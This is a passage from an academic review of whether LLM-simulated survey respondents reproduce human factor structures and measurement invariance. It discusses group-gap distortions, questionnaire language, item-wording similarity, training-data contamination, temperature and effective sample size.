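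Chen and colleagues gave models profiles but no earlier answers, and found that the models exaggerated group differences instead. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the human gap on the American questions and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. In 28 per cent of the World Values Survey comparisons, the model produced a gap of at least 25 percentage points where real groups differed by 10 at most. Real people with different levels of education differ by less than 5 points on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, but the simulated answers differed by 74 points.

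The two studies probably disagree partly because they count differences between groups in different ways. Wang and colleagues included only pairs of groups that really differ, so their main figure cannot show simulated gaps where no real gap exists. Chen and colleagues included questions on which real groups hardly differ, where almost any simulated gap is an exaggeration. They also had only about 100 simulated respondents per question, and the difference between the highest and lowest of several small groups is often large by chance. But chance cannot explain their most extreme results. Political views account for about 10 per cent of the variance in people's attitudes to gender roles and for 60 to 69 per cent in the models' answers. If seven political groups did not differ at all, chance would produce a figure of about 6 per cent in a sample of 100.

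The gap between simulated groups also depends on how the researcher records answers. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another agree with a statement, and a model reproduces these probabilities exactly. If the researcher averages the probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, the gap is 20 points. If the model gives its most likely answer every time, everyone in one group agrees and nobody in the other does, so the gap is 100 points. The figures from Chen and colleagues come from single answers, which rarely changed when they ran the same prompt twice.

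The audit and the results of Chen and colleagues are easier to reconcile than they look, because they use different units. Suppose the averages of two equally large groups are half a human standard deviation apart, both among people and in the simulation. Group membership then explains about 6 per cent of the variance among people. If the simulated scores have half the human standard deviation, it explains 25 per cent of the variance among simulated respondents. The median model in the audit had about half the human spread on single items, so the audit's role gap can be the right size in points and still be far too large relative to the differences between simulated employees.

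The flattening is harder to reconcile with the audit. Wang and colleagues tested fairly small models, and within a family the larger version reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the gaps on the inequality survey. Even their best models, including hosted ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, reproduced only about 60 per cent of the gaps, against 82 per cent for the regression. The subject of the survey may matter more than the model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that role had the strongest effect because the link between being a manager and being engaged is common in the organisational literature. Training data may contain much less about how Catholics and atheists differ on retirement income.

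Simulated respondents can understate one group difference and reverse another on the same question. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which simulated respondents predicted which of 21 questions would separate groups, and in which direction, for three of four kinds of group. One question asked how long people kept their windows open. City residents kept them open longer than people in the surrounding county by 0.41 standard deviations, but the model predicted a difference of 0.07. The model also predicted that Black respondents would keep them open for less time than White respondents, by 0.41 standard deviations, but they actually kept them open longer, by 0.11.

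Errors like this may come from outsiders' descriptions of a group. The review *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a comparison in which models assigned a demographic identity gave answers closer to what outsiders expect of the group than to what its members say. It adds that accuracy can be lower for older people and for historically disadvantaged groups. In the audit, the overall score differed between men and women by .047 for the median model, which is hardly more than sampling noise. Only 23 of the 100 employees were men.

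### The language of the questionnaire

Countries often differ in language as well as in the attribute under study, so a simulated comparison between them also depends on how the prompt's language affects the model's answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the models 30 of the employees' profiles and the questionnaires in both Lithuanian and English. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages, compared with 0.05 points between two runs in the same language. The difference between languages ranged from 0.13 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok 4.1.

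The items mostly kept their order, with an average correlation of .89 between the two languages, but some shifted much more than others. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average shift was 0.30 points and the largest was 2.10. Such uneven shifts would probably break scalar invariance between the language versions, although the audit did not test this. Translation also changes people's answers, and no real employees answered in both languages, so it is unclear how much of the 0.26 is error.

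Language also affects scores when the model is given no profile. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models 21 questionnaires in eight languages and asked them to answer as someone taking a psychological test. On 43 of 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5 to 20.2 per cent of the maximum score. On a five-point scale, 5 per cent is a quarter of a point, close to the average shift in the audit. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love.

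When a prompt has no profile, its language is a clue about who is answering, so the Arabic result may partly reflect a real difference between Arabic and English speakers. Xie and colleagues compared the models' answers across languages, but not with the answers of people who speak them. In the audit, by contrast, the profile already described a Lithuanian employee, and switching to English gave the model no new facts about that person. A researcher who simulates Dutch employees in Dutch and Lithuanian employees in Lithuanian cannot tell how much of the gap between the groups comes from the profiles and how much from the language. Running both sets of profiles in both languages would separate the two effects.

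## Can a model reproduce a factor structure from the wording of the questions alone?

Some simulated samples have come close to scalar invariance with human ones, but the factors may have come from the questions alone. Questionnaires include several items for each construct. These items are similar in meaning, and people's answers partly follow that similarity. A program that responds only to the meaning of the items could therefore produce the expected factors without representing any differences between people.

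In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) point out that someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will almost certainly give the same rating to "Tomorrow is Tuesday". Few items are linked that tightly, but someone who likes working at a company will probably also say they don't want to quit. The researchers call this the semantic theory of survey response. Once we have a respondent's first answer, the wording of the items partly determines the others, though it doesn't predict that first answer.

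In a simulated sample, the first answer on a subscale can be random. Suppose a language model answers two five-item subscales, on engagement and on workload, in one prompt. It picks its answer to the first engagement item at random. On each later engagement item, it repeats that first answer with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise picks a new one at random. It then does the same for workload, starting with a new random answer. Across the sample, the first item of each subscale correlates .80 with each later item, the later items correlate .64 with one another, and items from different subscales do not correlate. A two-factor model fits these data perfectly, even if all the simulated respondents have the same profile.

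Real models vary their first answers very little when the profile stays the same, so most differences in those answers probably come from the profiles. But the meaning of the items can still determine which answers correlate. That would explain how Cipriani and colleagues found clear factors with profiles that contained little more than age and gender.

### Predicting correlations without asking anyone

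Arnulf and colleagues used two text-analysis programs to rate how similar each pair of items is in meaning. One of them judges words by the texts in which they occur. It can recognise that "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" are close in meaning (.80) although they share no words, and that "the radius of spheres" and "the music of spheres" are not (.01). The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in real correlations between items these ratings explained in four Norwegian samples:

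| Questionnaires | Respondents | Variation explained by similarity | CFI of the factor model in people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1,649 | 79% | .93 |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 255 | 53% | .82 |
| Several leadership theories, job attitudes and work outcomes | 981 | 47% | .85 |
| Big Five personality traits | 5,332 | 0.4% | .85 |

The 79 per cent for leadership depends partly on signs the researchers supplied. The programs rate "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar, so they cannot predict negative correlations. The researchers therefore made the similarity negative whenever an item about passive leadership was paired with an item from another scale. This gave the right sign to 255 of the 264 negative correlations, out of 990 correlations in total. If the positive correlations averaged .40 and the negative ones −.25, both with a standard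 deviation of .20, knowing the sign alone would explain about two thirds of the variation.

In a second analysis, the researchers added information about which scales the two items belonged to. The average predicted correlation for every pair of scales then equalled the observed average, as it always does in a regression with a separate constant for each pair of scales.

Arnulf and colleagues conclude that writing items with similar meanings is an easy way to get good fit in a confirmatory factor analysis. This is plausible, but their four samples support it only weakly. CFI was highest in the sample where the wording explained the most, but the other three samples do not follow this pattern, and the personality questionnaire had the lowest RMSEA of the four.

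In the sample of 255 employees, the similarities also matched the pattern expected if good leadership improves work by raising motivation. In the Lithuanian audit, 36 of 37 models got the direction of a similar causal chain right, which they might have done from the wording alone.

### From word counts to embeddings

Current studies measure the similarity between items with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is the same formula as Tucker's congruence, applied to embeddings instead of loadings. The similarities for all pairs of items form a table that looks like a correlation matrix, and researchers can run a factor analysis on it without any survey answers.

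Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, derived factors from the wording of 50 Big Five items and compared the result with the answers of 874,434 people. Across pairs of items, similarity in meaning correlated .46 with similarity in people's answers. Several rules for choosing the number of factors produced a tie between five and six. With five, the congruence between each factor and its closest human counterpart ranged from .92 for openness to .52 for agreeableness, and two of the factors mixed extraversion items with agreeableness items. The match is far from perfect, but it suggests that Arnulf and colleagues' failure with a personality questionnaire was partly due to their older programs.

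Embeddings still represent opposites poorly. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, found that a popular embedding model rated "I am the life of the party" as slightly more similar to "I keep in the background" (.35) than to "I make friends easily" (.32). They trained this model further, first on pairs of contradictory sentences, so that contradictions would get negative similarities, and then on about 74,000 correlations between items from human surveys.

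On 246 items that 387 Americans had answered, accuracy (the correlation between predicted and real correlations) was .33 for the original model and .59 for the retrained one. The .59 does not come from wording alone, because the retrained model also learned from how people answered other questions. A large language model probably also relies on more than wording, since its training data contain a great deal of text about people as well as the questionnaires' vocabulary.

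The retrained model's accuracy was much higher for correlations between whole scales (.84) than for those between single items, although the typical error was only slightly smaller (.16 versus .17). Correlations between scales differ more from one another, so an error of the same size affects their order less. Hommel and Arslan estimate that a positive correlation predicted by their model is about as accurate as one from a pilot study with 20 people.

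Accuracy also varied by subject, from .34 for attitudes to .75 for items about work. Attitude items are less correlated with one another, which leaves less to predict. The items about work included some from the engagement questionnaire that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used in their audit. Reproducing the structure of that questionnaire in a simulated sample may therefore take little more than what a much smaller program can predict from the text.

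### A distress scale with no respondents

Most of this research used established questionnaires, whose developers had already removed the items that didn't work. In *Deep Semantics Analysis for Scale Development*, Milano, Pizzo and colleagues (2026) instead used all 58 draft items of a scale of distress among university students. They translated the items from Italian into English and computed their embeddings. The similarities between the embeddings correlated .57 with the correlations between items in Italian students' answers.

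A factor analysis of the similarities gave six factors. When the researchers fitted this structure to the answers of 367 students, the CFI was .88 and the RMSEA about .07. The fit is borderline, but the structure that the scale's developers had derived from 326 students' answers to the draft items fitted no better by CFI, which was also .88.

The comparison is less even than it looks because Milano and colleagues tried five cut-offs for how strongly an item had to load on its factor, and kept the one whose structure fitted best in the same 367 students. The two structures also contain different items, with an overall overlap of 64 per cent, so their equal CFIs do not mean that they describe the same answers equally well.

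The embeddings did not reproduce demoralisation, a factor in the human data, at all. Its items are about the future, the point of studying and joy, and they share little vocabulary. The analysis instead grouped three items on procrastinating, lying about exams and sacrificing free time. Their alpha was only .60, and Milano and colleagues suspect that they group together because they all describe concrete actions.

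The extra factor may also result from the rule for choosing the number of factors, which keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than a single item. Yanitski and Westbury report that Garrido and colleagues (2025) tried this rule on embeddings from 500 pools of personality items, and that it produced too many dimensions and never the right number.

The distress items also make the task easy. Many repeat phrases such as "as a student" or "thinking about University made me", and items for the same factor often share the same phrase. Milano and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition almost certainly helped. Rewriting the items so that shared phrases no longer match the factors would show how much it helped.

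### Factors from meaningless questions

People's answers can also pass the usual statistical checks when a questionnaire measures no construct. In three experiments published in 2017, the psychometrician Andrew Maul gave people questionnaires deliberately made impossible to interpret. In one, the statements were about whether a person's "gavagai", a nonsense word, can change. In another, all the items were identical. The answers still produced high alphas and good fit for a single factor.

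The explanation is probably similar to the one for the simulated sample with a random first answer. Someone who has agreed with one statement about gavagai has no reason to disagree with the next. Different people start with different answers and then stay consistent, which is enough to produce a high alpha and a single factor. The weakness is therefore partly in the tests, since people could exploit anything that a language model exploits to pass them.

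One defense of the tests is that they did find something real. People may have imagined different things when they read "gavagai", some easier to change than others. The factor could then represent how changeable each person thought their own version was. That is a real difference between respondents, but a researcher wouldn't have named the scale after it.

A single factor is also the easiest structure to produce. To reproduce five factors, respondents have to treat items for different factors differently, which they can't do if the items are identical. Maul's results therefore cast more doubt on alpha and one-factor models than on a match with a detailed human structure. Producing such a match requires at least the meaning of the items, which a language model has.

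### What similar meanings cannot explain

Similarity in meaning isn't a defect in a scale, because if two engagement items were unrelated in meaning, at least one of them would probably be a bad item. Yanitski and Westbury describe a set of items as a proposal, in ordinary language, about what a construct contains. The proposal passes a test when people's answers group the items in the same way, and it can fail, as it did for demoralisation.

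Human answers can still carry information about the respondents if the semantic theory is right. The theory explains why someone who enjoys their work agrees with several statements to that effect, but not why that person enjoys work and a colleague does not. When people differ in their first answer, the cause is usually a difference between them. On the causal account of validity that Borsboom and colleagues defend, this causal link makes the questionnaire a measurement. Simulated respondents may differ in their first answer because of a random draw or a stereotype, and the same factors would follow.

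The wording also leaves much of the human pattern unexplained. A correlation of .57 accounts for about a third of the variation in how item pairs rank, and one of .46 for about a fifth. Sampling error in the human data cannot account for the rest, because correcting for it raised Hommel and Arslan's figure only from .57 to .59.

Some of the factor structure that wording doesn't explain comes from experiences that tend to occur together even though they are described in different language. Yanitski and Westbury cite a study by Kojima and colleagues (2026) of 145 psychiatric symptoms, in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the embeddings. If a simulated sample reproduced that factor, the model would have to be using information about which symptoms occur together, not just the similarity between items. It could have learned this from medical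 texts, so even this result would not show that the simulated patients differ from one another as real patients do.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) takes the more favourable view that language models capture crucial aspects of the deeper structure of human belief systems. This is compatible with the evidence from embeddings, because a model can learn from text both which opinions people tend to hold together and which sentences mean the same thing. Simulated respondents also handle opposites better than embeddings do. In the Lithuanian audit, ordinary and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively for every model, which would not have happened if the answers reflected simple similarity.

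### Has the model seen the questionnaire before?

A model could also reproduce the factor structure because its training data contained the questionnaire, its scoring key, published tables of loadings or files of people's answers. Unlike inference from the wording, this is possible only for questionnaires that were already public.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires about personality, values, morality and dark traits. When they removed the key word from an item, the models supplied it 39 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time. When they asked for an item by its number, the average model's text was about as similar to the real item as a short definition of the trait was. GPT-5 again did clearly better, but most models had memorised the gist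 of the items at best.

The models assigned items to the right trait almost perfectly, with an average score of .94 out of 1. GPT-4o-mini, which Cipriani and colleagues used, scored .95. These scores are weak evidence that the models memorized the items, although Han and colleagues count them as contamination. Anyone who knows what extraversion means can guess that an item about being talkative belongs to it.

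Remembering the scoring key could help a model give related answers to items that measure the same trait. Matching human loadings from memory would be harder, because the model would have to recall that one item loads .8 and another .4, and then make its answers to the second depend less on the trait. Han and colleagues show that some models can choose answers to reach a given score, but not that they can match loadings in this way.

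New scales are the clearest way to rule out memory. Cipriani and colleagues' two new scales could not have been in GPT-4o-mini's training data, yet they came closest to scalar invariance. The existing scale with a public dataset did not reach it, although memory should have helped there. The researchers had chosen the new scales' items to suit the simulated answers, so the comparison is confounded, but memory cannot explain the new scales' good results. In the Lithuanian audit, models that recalled more items word for word did not match the human data better overall.

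Memory may matter more when a model has to predict particular people's answers. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, used two surveys, giving three models some of each person's answers and having them predict the rest. Their baseline, which used only embeddings, turned every possible answer into a sentence and chose the one most similar to a sentence the person had already agreed to. The data are public for the survey about automated cars but not for the one about light electric vehicles.

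The language models always beat the baseline on the public survey, but on the unpublished one they did no better than the baseline when they had only a fifth of each person's answers. The same pattern appears in how well the completed data reproduced the variances and covariances of the human answers, measured on an index from 0 to 1. With a fifth of the answers known, the language models scored .91 to .94 on the public survey, compared with .71 and .74 for the embedding methods. On the unpublished survey, the language models scored .87 to .91 and the embedding methods .91 and .95.

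Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models relied on general semantic information when they had no memorised answers. But automated cars are a more widely studied subject, so the models may have learned more about what people think of them without having seen this dataset. A new survey about automated cars would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Tests that separate the explanations

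A researcher can vary the items and the profiles to find out where the factors come from. The predictions below assume that the model receives all the items in one prompt:

| Change | If wording produces the factors | If memory does | If differences described in the profiles do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase published items without changing their meaning | The factors stay | They weaken, unless the model recognises the questionnaire | They stay |
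| Write new items about experiences that occur together but sound different | The items split into separate factors | The model has no published structure to copy | They form one factor, if the profiles describe those experiences |
| Give every simulated respondent the same profile | The factors stay, though the answers vary less | They stay, though the answers vary less | They disappear |

The last test is the easiest to run because it needs no new items or new human data. It also helps to send each item in a separate prompt, since any correlations that remain with identical profiles would then point to an error in the procedure.

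For someone developing a scale, it may not matter that the wording produced the factors. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study by Feraco and Toffalini (2025) that compared embeddings of items on character strengths with the answers of 31,697 people. Every factor model that fitted the embeddings also fitted the people's answers, but so did about half of the models that did not fit the embeddings. A structure that fits the embeddings is therefore worth testing on people, and one that does not may be too. Embeddings provide this information without profiles, temperature settings or thousands of simulated answers, so a simulated sample is worth the extra work only if it is more informative.

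A model can do so at the scalar level. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* explains that the semantic theory predicts how answers relate to one another, not how high they are. The nearly equal intercepts on Cipriani and colleagues' AI anxiety scale therefore need a further explanation. GPT-4o-mini may have picked up how strongly each statement is worded, or how common each worry is. Either would help it predict a population's average answers without representing how anxiety differs from person to person. In the study of information technology, the simulated answers fitted the six factors well but did not match the differences between real people.

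## Which assumptions of the tests fail when the respondent is a model?

Factor analysis treats each row of a data file as a separate respondent who had some level of engagement before reading the first item. The software also runs on simulated samples, since they are tables of numbers too. The calculations are still correct, but the results mean something different because several assumptions that hold at least roughly for people are false for simulated respondents or depend on settings the researcher chose.

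### Where the covariance comes from

In a panel, two engagement items correlate because people who enjoy their work tend to agree with both. In a simulated sample, one model produces all the answers, and only the profiles and the random draws differ.

Let P be a profile and X₁ and X₂ a simulated respondent's answers to two items. Let m₁(P) and m₂(P) be the average answers the model would give if the researcher repeated each item many times with that profile. The covariance of the two items is then the sum of two parts:

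Cov(X₁, X₂) = Cov[m₁(P), m₂(P)] + average over profiles of Cov(X₁, X₂ | P)

The expression before the plus sign compares profiles with one another. The expression after it is the covariance that remains among answers given with the same profile. If each item has its own prompt, the model draws the two answers independently once the profile is fixed, so nothing remains:

Cov(X₁, X₂) = Cov[m₁(P), m₂(P)]

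Suppose half the profiles describe managers and half describe other staff. The model's answers to an item about energy average 3.8 for managers and 3.2 for other staff, and its answers to an item about enthusiasm average 3.9 and 3.1. Each group's average is 0.3 points from the midpoint between the two groups on the first item and 0.4 points on the second, so the covariance between the items is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, however much the individual draws vary.

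If all the profiles are identical, the covariance is zero and there is no common factor. A one-factor model still fits such data, with every loading at zero. Borsboom and colleagues mention a demonstration by Wood in which coin tosses, counted as answers to test items, fit the Rasch model perfectly. Answers generated from identical profiles in separate prompts behave like these coin tosses.

When the profiles differ and each item is asked in a separate prompt, every factor in the answers comes from the profile text. A single factor appears if the expected answers all depend on one number, g(P), that the model in effect derives from the profile P, apart from deviations that are unrelated across items. That number then takes the place of the latent variable.

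Song and Hong sent the model each item separately and still found alphas of about .94 for digital skills. When the model answered three times for each of 200 profiles, the intraclass correlation of the skill estimates was about .96 for computers and .95 for mobile devices, so nearly all the differences between simulated respondents came from the profiles. Yet a keyword search found mentions of digital devices or services in only 29 per cent of the profiles, and signs of low ability in 6 per cent. Most of the common factor must therefore reflect what the model inferred from other details, such as age, education and occupation.

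When prompts are separate, having p distinct profiles also limits the number of factors to at most p − 1. Borsboom and colleagues cite a related result about people: a population made up of p types has the same means, variances and covariances as one that varies continuously on p − 1 factors. Covariances alone therefore can't distinguish the Big Five traits from six types of person. In the example above, a factor analysis would suggest that engagement varies continuously, although the language model has only two levels of it, one for managers and one for everyone else.

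In Cipriani and colleagues' study of information technology, the profiles gave only age and gender. If the expected answers changed linearly with age and differed by a constant amount between men and women, asking each item in a separate prompt could have produced at most two factors, whereas the scale is meant to have six. If the six factors in the simulated answers are really distinct, most of what separates them came from the shared prompt or from more complicated effects of age.

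### When all items share a prompt

When a model answers several items in one prompt, its earlier answers influence its later ones, so answers can covary even when the profile is the same. Sühr and colleagues analysed 100 runs of GPT-4 that had no profiles and kept all previous answers in the prompt. Differences between profiles therefore could not have caused the covariance, and the low loading of the item about being inventive describes how GPT-4's earlier answers affected its later ones. In other experiments, the researchers set the first answer at random to create more variation, but this did not produce measurement invariance either.

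A researcher can separate the two sources of covariance by giving the model the whole questionnaire several times with each profile. Covariance across repetitions of the same profile comes from earlier answers, and covariance between the profiles' average answers comes mostly from the profile text.

A good simulation needs the covariance that arises when a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. Real people of the same age, sex and occupation still differ in engagement, so their answers to engagement items correlate. However well the model predicts each item, it can reproduce this correlation only if the items share a prompt and each answer changes its predictions for later items by the right amount.

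We can use the factor model to calculate how much earlier answers should shift the next one. Suppose all items have a variance of 1 and a loading of .7, and the profile contains no information about engagement. If the first answer is one standard deviation above average, the expected second answer should be .49 standard deviations above average. After nine answers that average one standard deviation above the mean, the expected tenth should be about .90 above it. A model that always adjusted correctly, and scattered its answers as people do, would reproduce the panel's whole distribution of answers. It would pass even strict invariance, although its simulated respondents had no fixed level of engagement before the first item.

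To test how much a model's first answer affects its later ones, researchers could insert a chosen first answer, measure how far the later answers move, and compare that shift with the one predicted by a regression on human data. A shift that is too large would help explain correlations that are too strong.

### Scatter that the researcher sets

In people, the residual variance of an item is a fact about the item and the population. In a simulated sample, it depends partly on the temperature. For the team leader in the first example, the raw scores (logits) of the answers 1 to 5 were −1, 1, 2, 3 and 0. Suppose a less enthusiastic colleague has the same scores with those for 3 and 4 exchanged:

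| Temperature | Team leader's average answer | Variance of her answers | Colleague's average answer | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.59 | 0.55 | 3.19 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 3.85 | 0.16 | 3.10 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

At a temperature of 0, the answers have no random scatter, so all the residual variance comes from effects of the profile that are specific to individual items.

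Temperature affects more than strict invariance. The team leader's average rises by 0.41 points between the top and bottom rows, and the effect of the profile more than doubles. That growth depends on how close the leading answers are, which differs between items, so the loadings grow by different factors. If they all grew by the same factor, the growth would be counted as variance in the latent variable, and the invariance test would still find equal loadings.

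Averaging over prompts, as Cipriani and colleagues did, is another such setting. On a five-point scale, the average of three answers can take 13 values, including 3.33, which no person can choose. Meredith's definition requires respondents with the same standing on the latent variable to have the same distribution of answers, so averaged answers almost certainly violate it. Averaging also lowers the variance, so the differences in variance found on every subscale are hard to attribute to GPT-4o-mini itself.

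A researcher could choose a temperature at which the residual variances match the human ones, but passing the strict test would then be partly a result of the tuning. The pattern across items would be better evidence, because with ten items, adjusting the temperature can make one residual variance match, but the other nine could still differ.

Temperature is harder to interpret for models that reason before they answer. Song and Hong used a temperature of 1 and did not cut off unlikely answers, yet repeated answers varied much less than the human model implies. They suggest that the reasoning text may have narrowed the choice. Once the model has written that an elderly farmer rarely uses a computer, the digit that follows may be nearly certain. The first-token formula then no longer describes how much the answers vary for a given profile, so the researcher has to measure that variation by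 repeating the whole process, including the reasoning.

Residual variances can be equal in size but different in kind. Borsboom and colleagues describe two ways to understand the statement that John, given his intelligence, has a .70 probability of solving an item. John may be unpredictable and solve it on 70 per cent of occasions, or 70 per cent of people as intelligent as John may always solve it while the rest never do. To find out which is true, we would have to give John the same item many times and wipe his memory after each attempt, so the assumption that links the two interpretations cannot be tested in people.

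A new request wipes a language model's memory, so we can directly observe how answers scatter for a single profile. That scatter belongs to the simulated respondent in the first of these senses. Among people, part of the residual is probably stable for each person. Suppose an item has a loading of .7 and a residual variance of .51, half of which is stable in people. If engagement doesn't change, their answers on two occasions correlate at about .75. If the simulated residual is all random, the simulated answers correlate at only .49, although both samples have the same loading and residual variance.

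### How many respondents are there?

Every new member of a panel is another person from the population. Another simulated respondent only tells us more about the model, the profiles and the settings, which together we can call the generator. If the generator's average differs from the population's by some bias, the typical error of the simulated average is:

typical error = √(bias² + variance / N)

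Suppose the bias is 0.3 points and the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.8. The typical error is 0.304 with 250 simulated respondents and 0.300 with 10,000. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1, a random sample of 11 people is about as accurate. With 10,000 simulated respondents, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends only 0.016 points either side of the simulated average. This interval is correct for the model's average answer but misses the human average by a wide margin.

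Sampling may not be necessary. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked language models about their own behaviour 30 times per item. For seven of the models, the probabilities of their answers were also available. The averages over the 30 runs correlated .999 with the expected answers calculated from those probabilities. When each item has its own prompt, a simulated sample therefore estimates probabilities that the researcher can sometimes read directly. Using those probabilities would leave only the sampling error from the choice of profiles.

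Simulated respondents are cheap, which also makes statistical significance easy to reach. If simulated women score 0.05 standard deviations higher than simulated men, about 6,300 respondents per group give an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. Surveying that many people would be expensive. A significant result from a model shows only that the word "woman" in the profile has some effect.

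*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) repeated 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5, running each about 1,000 times without varied profiles. It pointed to fast, inexpensive samples without non-response as an advantage. In six studies, the answers to a central question hardly varied, so the planned analysis was impossible. In 1,026 of 1,030 runs of a study on moral values, the answer was the most conservative political position on offer, and in the other four it was moderate. The same answers from a sample of 1,030 people would be strong evidence about the population they came from, but here they are evidence about one prompt.

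The effect sizes were hard to interpret too. One study tests whether an expensive version of a cheap kind of gift seems more generous than a cheap version of an expensive kind. The effect was 0.78 standard deviations in a large human replication and 9.25 with GPT-3.5. This measure divides the difference by the variation in the answers, so the lack of variation between GPT-3.5's runs probably explains much of the gap.

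When researchers compare a panel with a simulated sample, the size of the panel limits the precision. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and the panel has 250 members, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.089 with 250 simulated respondents, 0.065 with 5,000 and 0.063 with infinitely many. Beyond a few thousand simulated respondents, only adding people to the panel would reduce the error much further.

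For claims about language models in general, each model is one case, however many answers it gives. Contreras collected 258,097 answers but weighted them so that each model counted once, for an effective sample of 25. Even 25 overstates the number of independent cases, because models from one developer share training data and methods.

### No common parent population

Meredith's theory of invariance concerns groups selected from one parent population. Suppose every answer across a whole workforce is the sum of an intercept, the loading times engagement, and a residual. If becoming a manager is related to engagement but not to the residuals, selecting only the managers changes the average and variance of engagement but not the intercepts, loadings or residual variances. We should then expect invariance between managers and other staff, and a failure needs an explanation, such as an item that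 means something different to managers.

A simulated sample is not a selection from the workforce, so there is no similar reason to expect equal factor loadings. If the loadings do turn out equal, it is probably because the model learned from human text to imitate the relevant differences between people.

A researcher can still combine both data files, treat the result as one population and test Meredith's equation. The test remains useful because unequal intercepts are a fault in the simulation, whatever their cause. But a pass is weaker evidence about untested items than it would be with two groups of people. If eight items work alike for managers and other staff, the groups' common origin is a reason to expect the same of a ninth. With a simulated sample, the ninth item depends on how well the model happens to imitate people on that subject.

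Sühr and colleagues raise the same problem about the questionnaires themselves, which developers calibrate on a defined population (English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, in the paper's example) that does not include language models. They also consider it unsettled whether a model should count as an individual, a population or something else.

### What could the latent variable be?

If a factor analysis of simulated answers produces a clean factor, the factor could stand for a trait of the model, a trait of the person in the profile, or the model's estimate of how such people answer:

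| | Trait of the model | Trait of the portrayed person | Estimate of how such people answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs within a sample from one model? | No | Yes, if the profiles describe real people | Yes |
| Would predict | The model's own behaviour | That person's behaviour | The answers of people who fit the profile |
| Cases to count | Models | Real people portrayed | Different profiles |

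Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Psychometrics* for studying traits of the model. A model learns from texts that contain traces of their many writers' personalities and values. Pellert and colleagues suggest that the model acquires traits in this way, "metaphorically speaking", that these traits may influence what it writes, and that questionnaires can reveal them.

Even if that view is right, such a trait cannot be the factor in a simulated sample from a single model, because a trait that is the same for all respondents has no variance and so cannot make their answers correlate. It could shift every average, for example by making all simulated employees too agreeable, but it could produce a factor only if the researcher pooled answers from several models.

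A researcher needs many models to find traits on which they differ. Contreras wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models from 17 developers. Five factors emerged, each with an alpha of at least .93. The factors replicated across the two halves of the runs, with a congruence of at least .957, but a confirmatory model fitted badly, with a CFI of .53.

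The study then compared these self-reports with behaviour. The models answered 20 ordinary requests five times each, and 151 people rated a selection of the answers. The correlation between self-reports and ratings averaged only .09 across the five factors (confidence interval −.07 to .18), although the ratings, while not perfectly reliable, were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78. On guardedness, which people rated most reliably, the correlation was −.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people judged it far more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, .40, but self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote.

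The items were written for language models, so borrowed human traits cannot explain the result. But with 25 models, the correlations for single factors are uncertain, and other requests might have brought out the behaviour better. Models may still have stable traits, but the result counts against using a questionnaire to find them, however reliable the answers are. The format also mattered, since the models' ranking on items that described a situation and offered four courses of action was unrelated to their ranking on the agreement ratings.

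### Differences between people and variation within one

Giving a questionnaire to one model repeatedly is like asking the same participant over and over, as Abdurahman and colleagues note, so it cannot replace giving it to many models. Borsboom and colleagues stress that a factor found in differences between people need not describe what happens within any one of them.

*Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) gives the example of typing. People who type faster make fewer errors, because good typists are both fast and accurate, but any one of them makes more errors when forced to type faster. *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (Molenaar, 2004) sets out the condition under which the pattern across people must match the pattern within each person. This condition, called ergodicity, requires that everyone follow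 the same process and that the process not change over time, which is rarely true of people.

Simulated respondents with identical profiles and separate prompts do meet this assumption, because 100 of them answering once is equivalent to one of them answering 100 times. This makes them unlike a real panel, in which no two members are interchangeable. Once the profiles differ, the pattern across respondents can again differ from the pattern across one respondent's repeated answers.

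The distinction weakens one of the comparisons by Sühr and colleagues. Their human loading for the item about being inventive comes from differences among 470 people, and GPT-4's much lower one comes from repeated runs of one model. If a single person could answer 100 times without remembering, the loading might be just as low. The comparison is good evidence against treating repeated runs as a sample of people, but weak evidence about whether GPT-4 has anything like openness. (The researchers themselves call it disputable to treat a model as a population.)

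Weinberger argues that a latent variable can be a cause only if it operates within a person. Borsboom (2015), commenting on this argument in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits it with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. With simulated respondents, researchers can test at least part of the question by changing one line of a profile and seeing which answers change.

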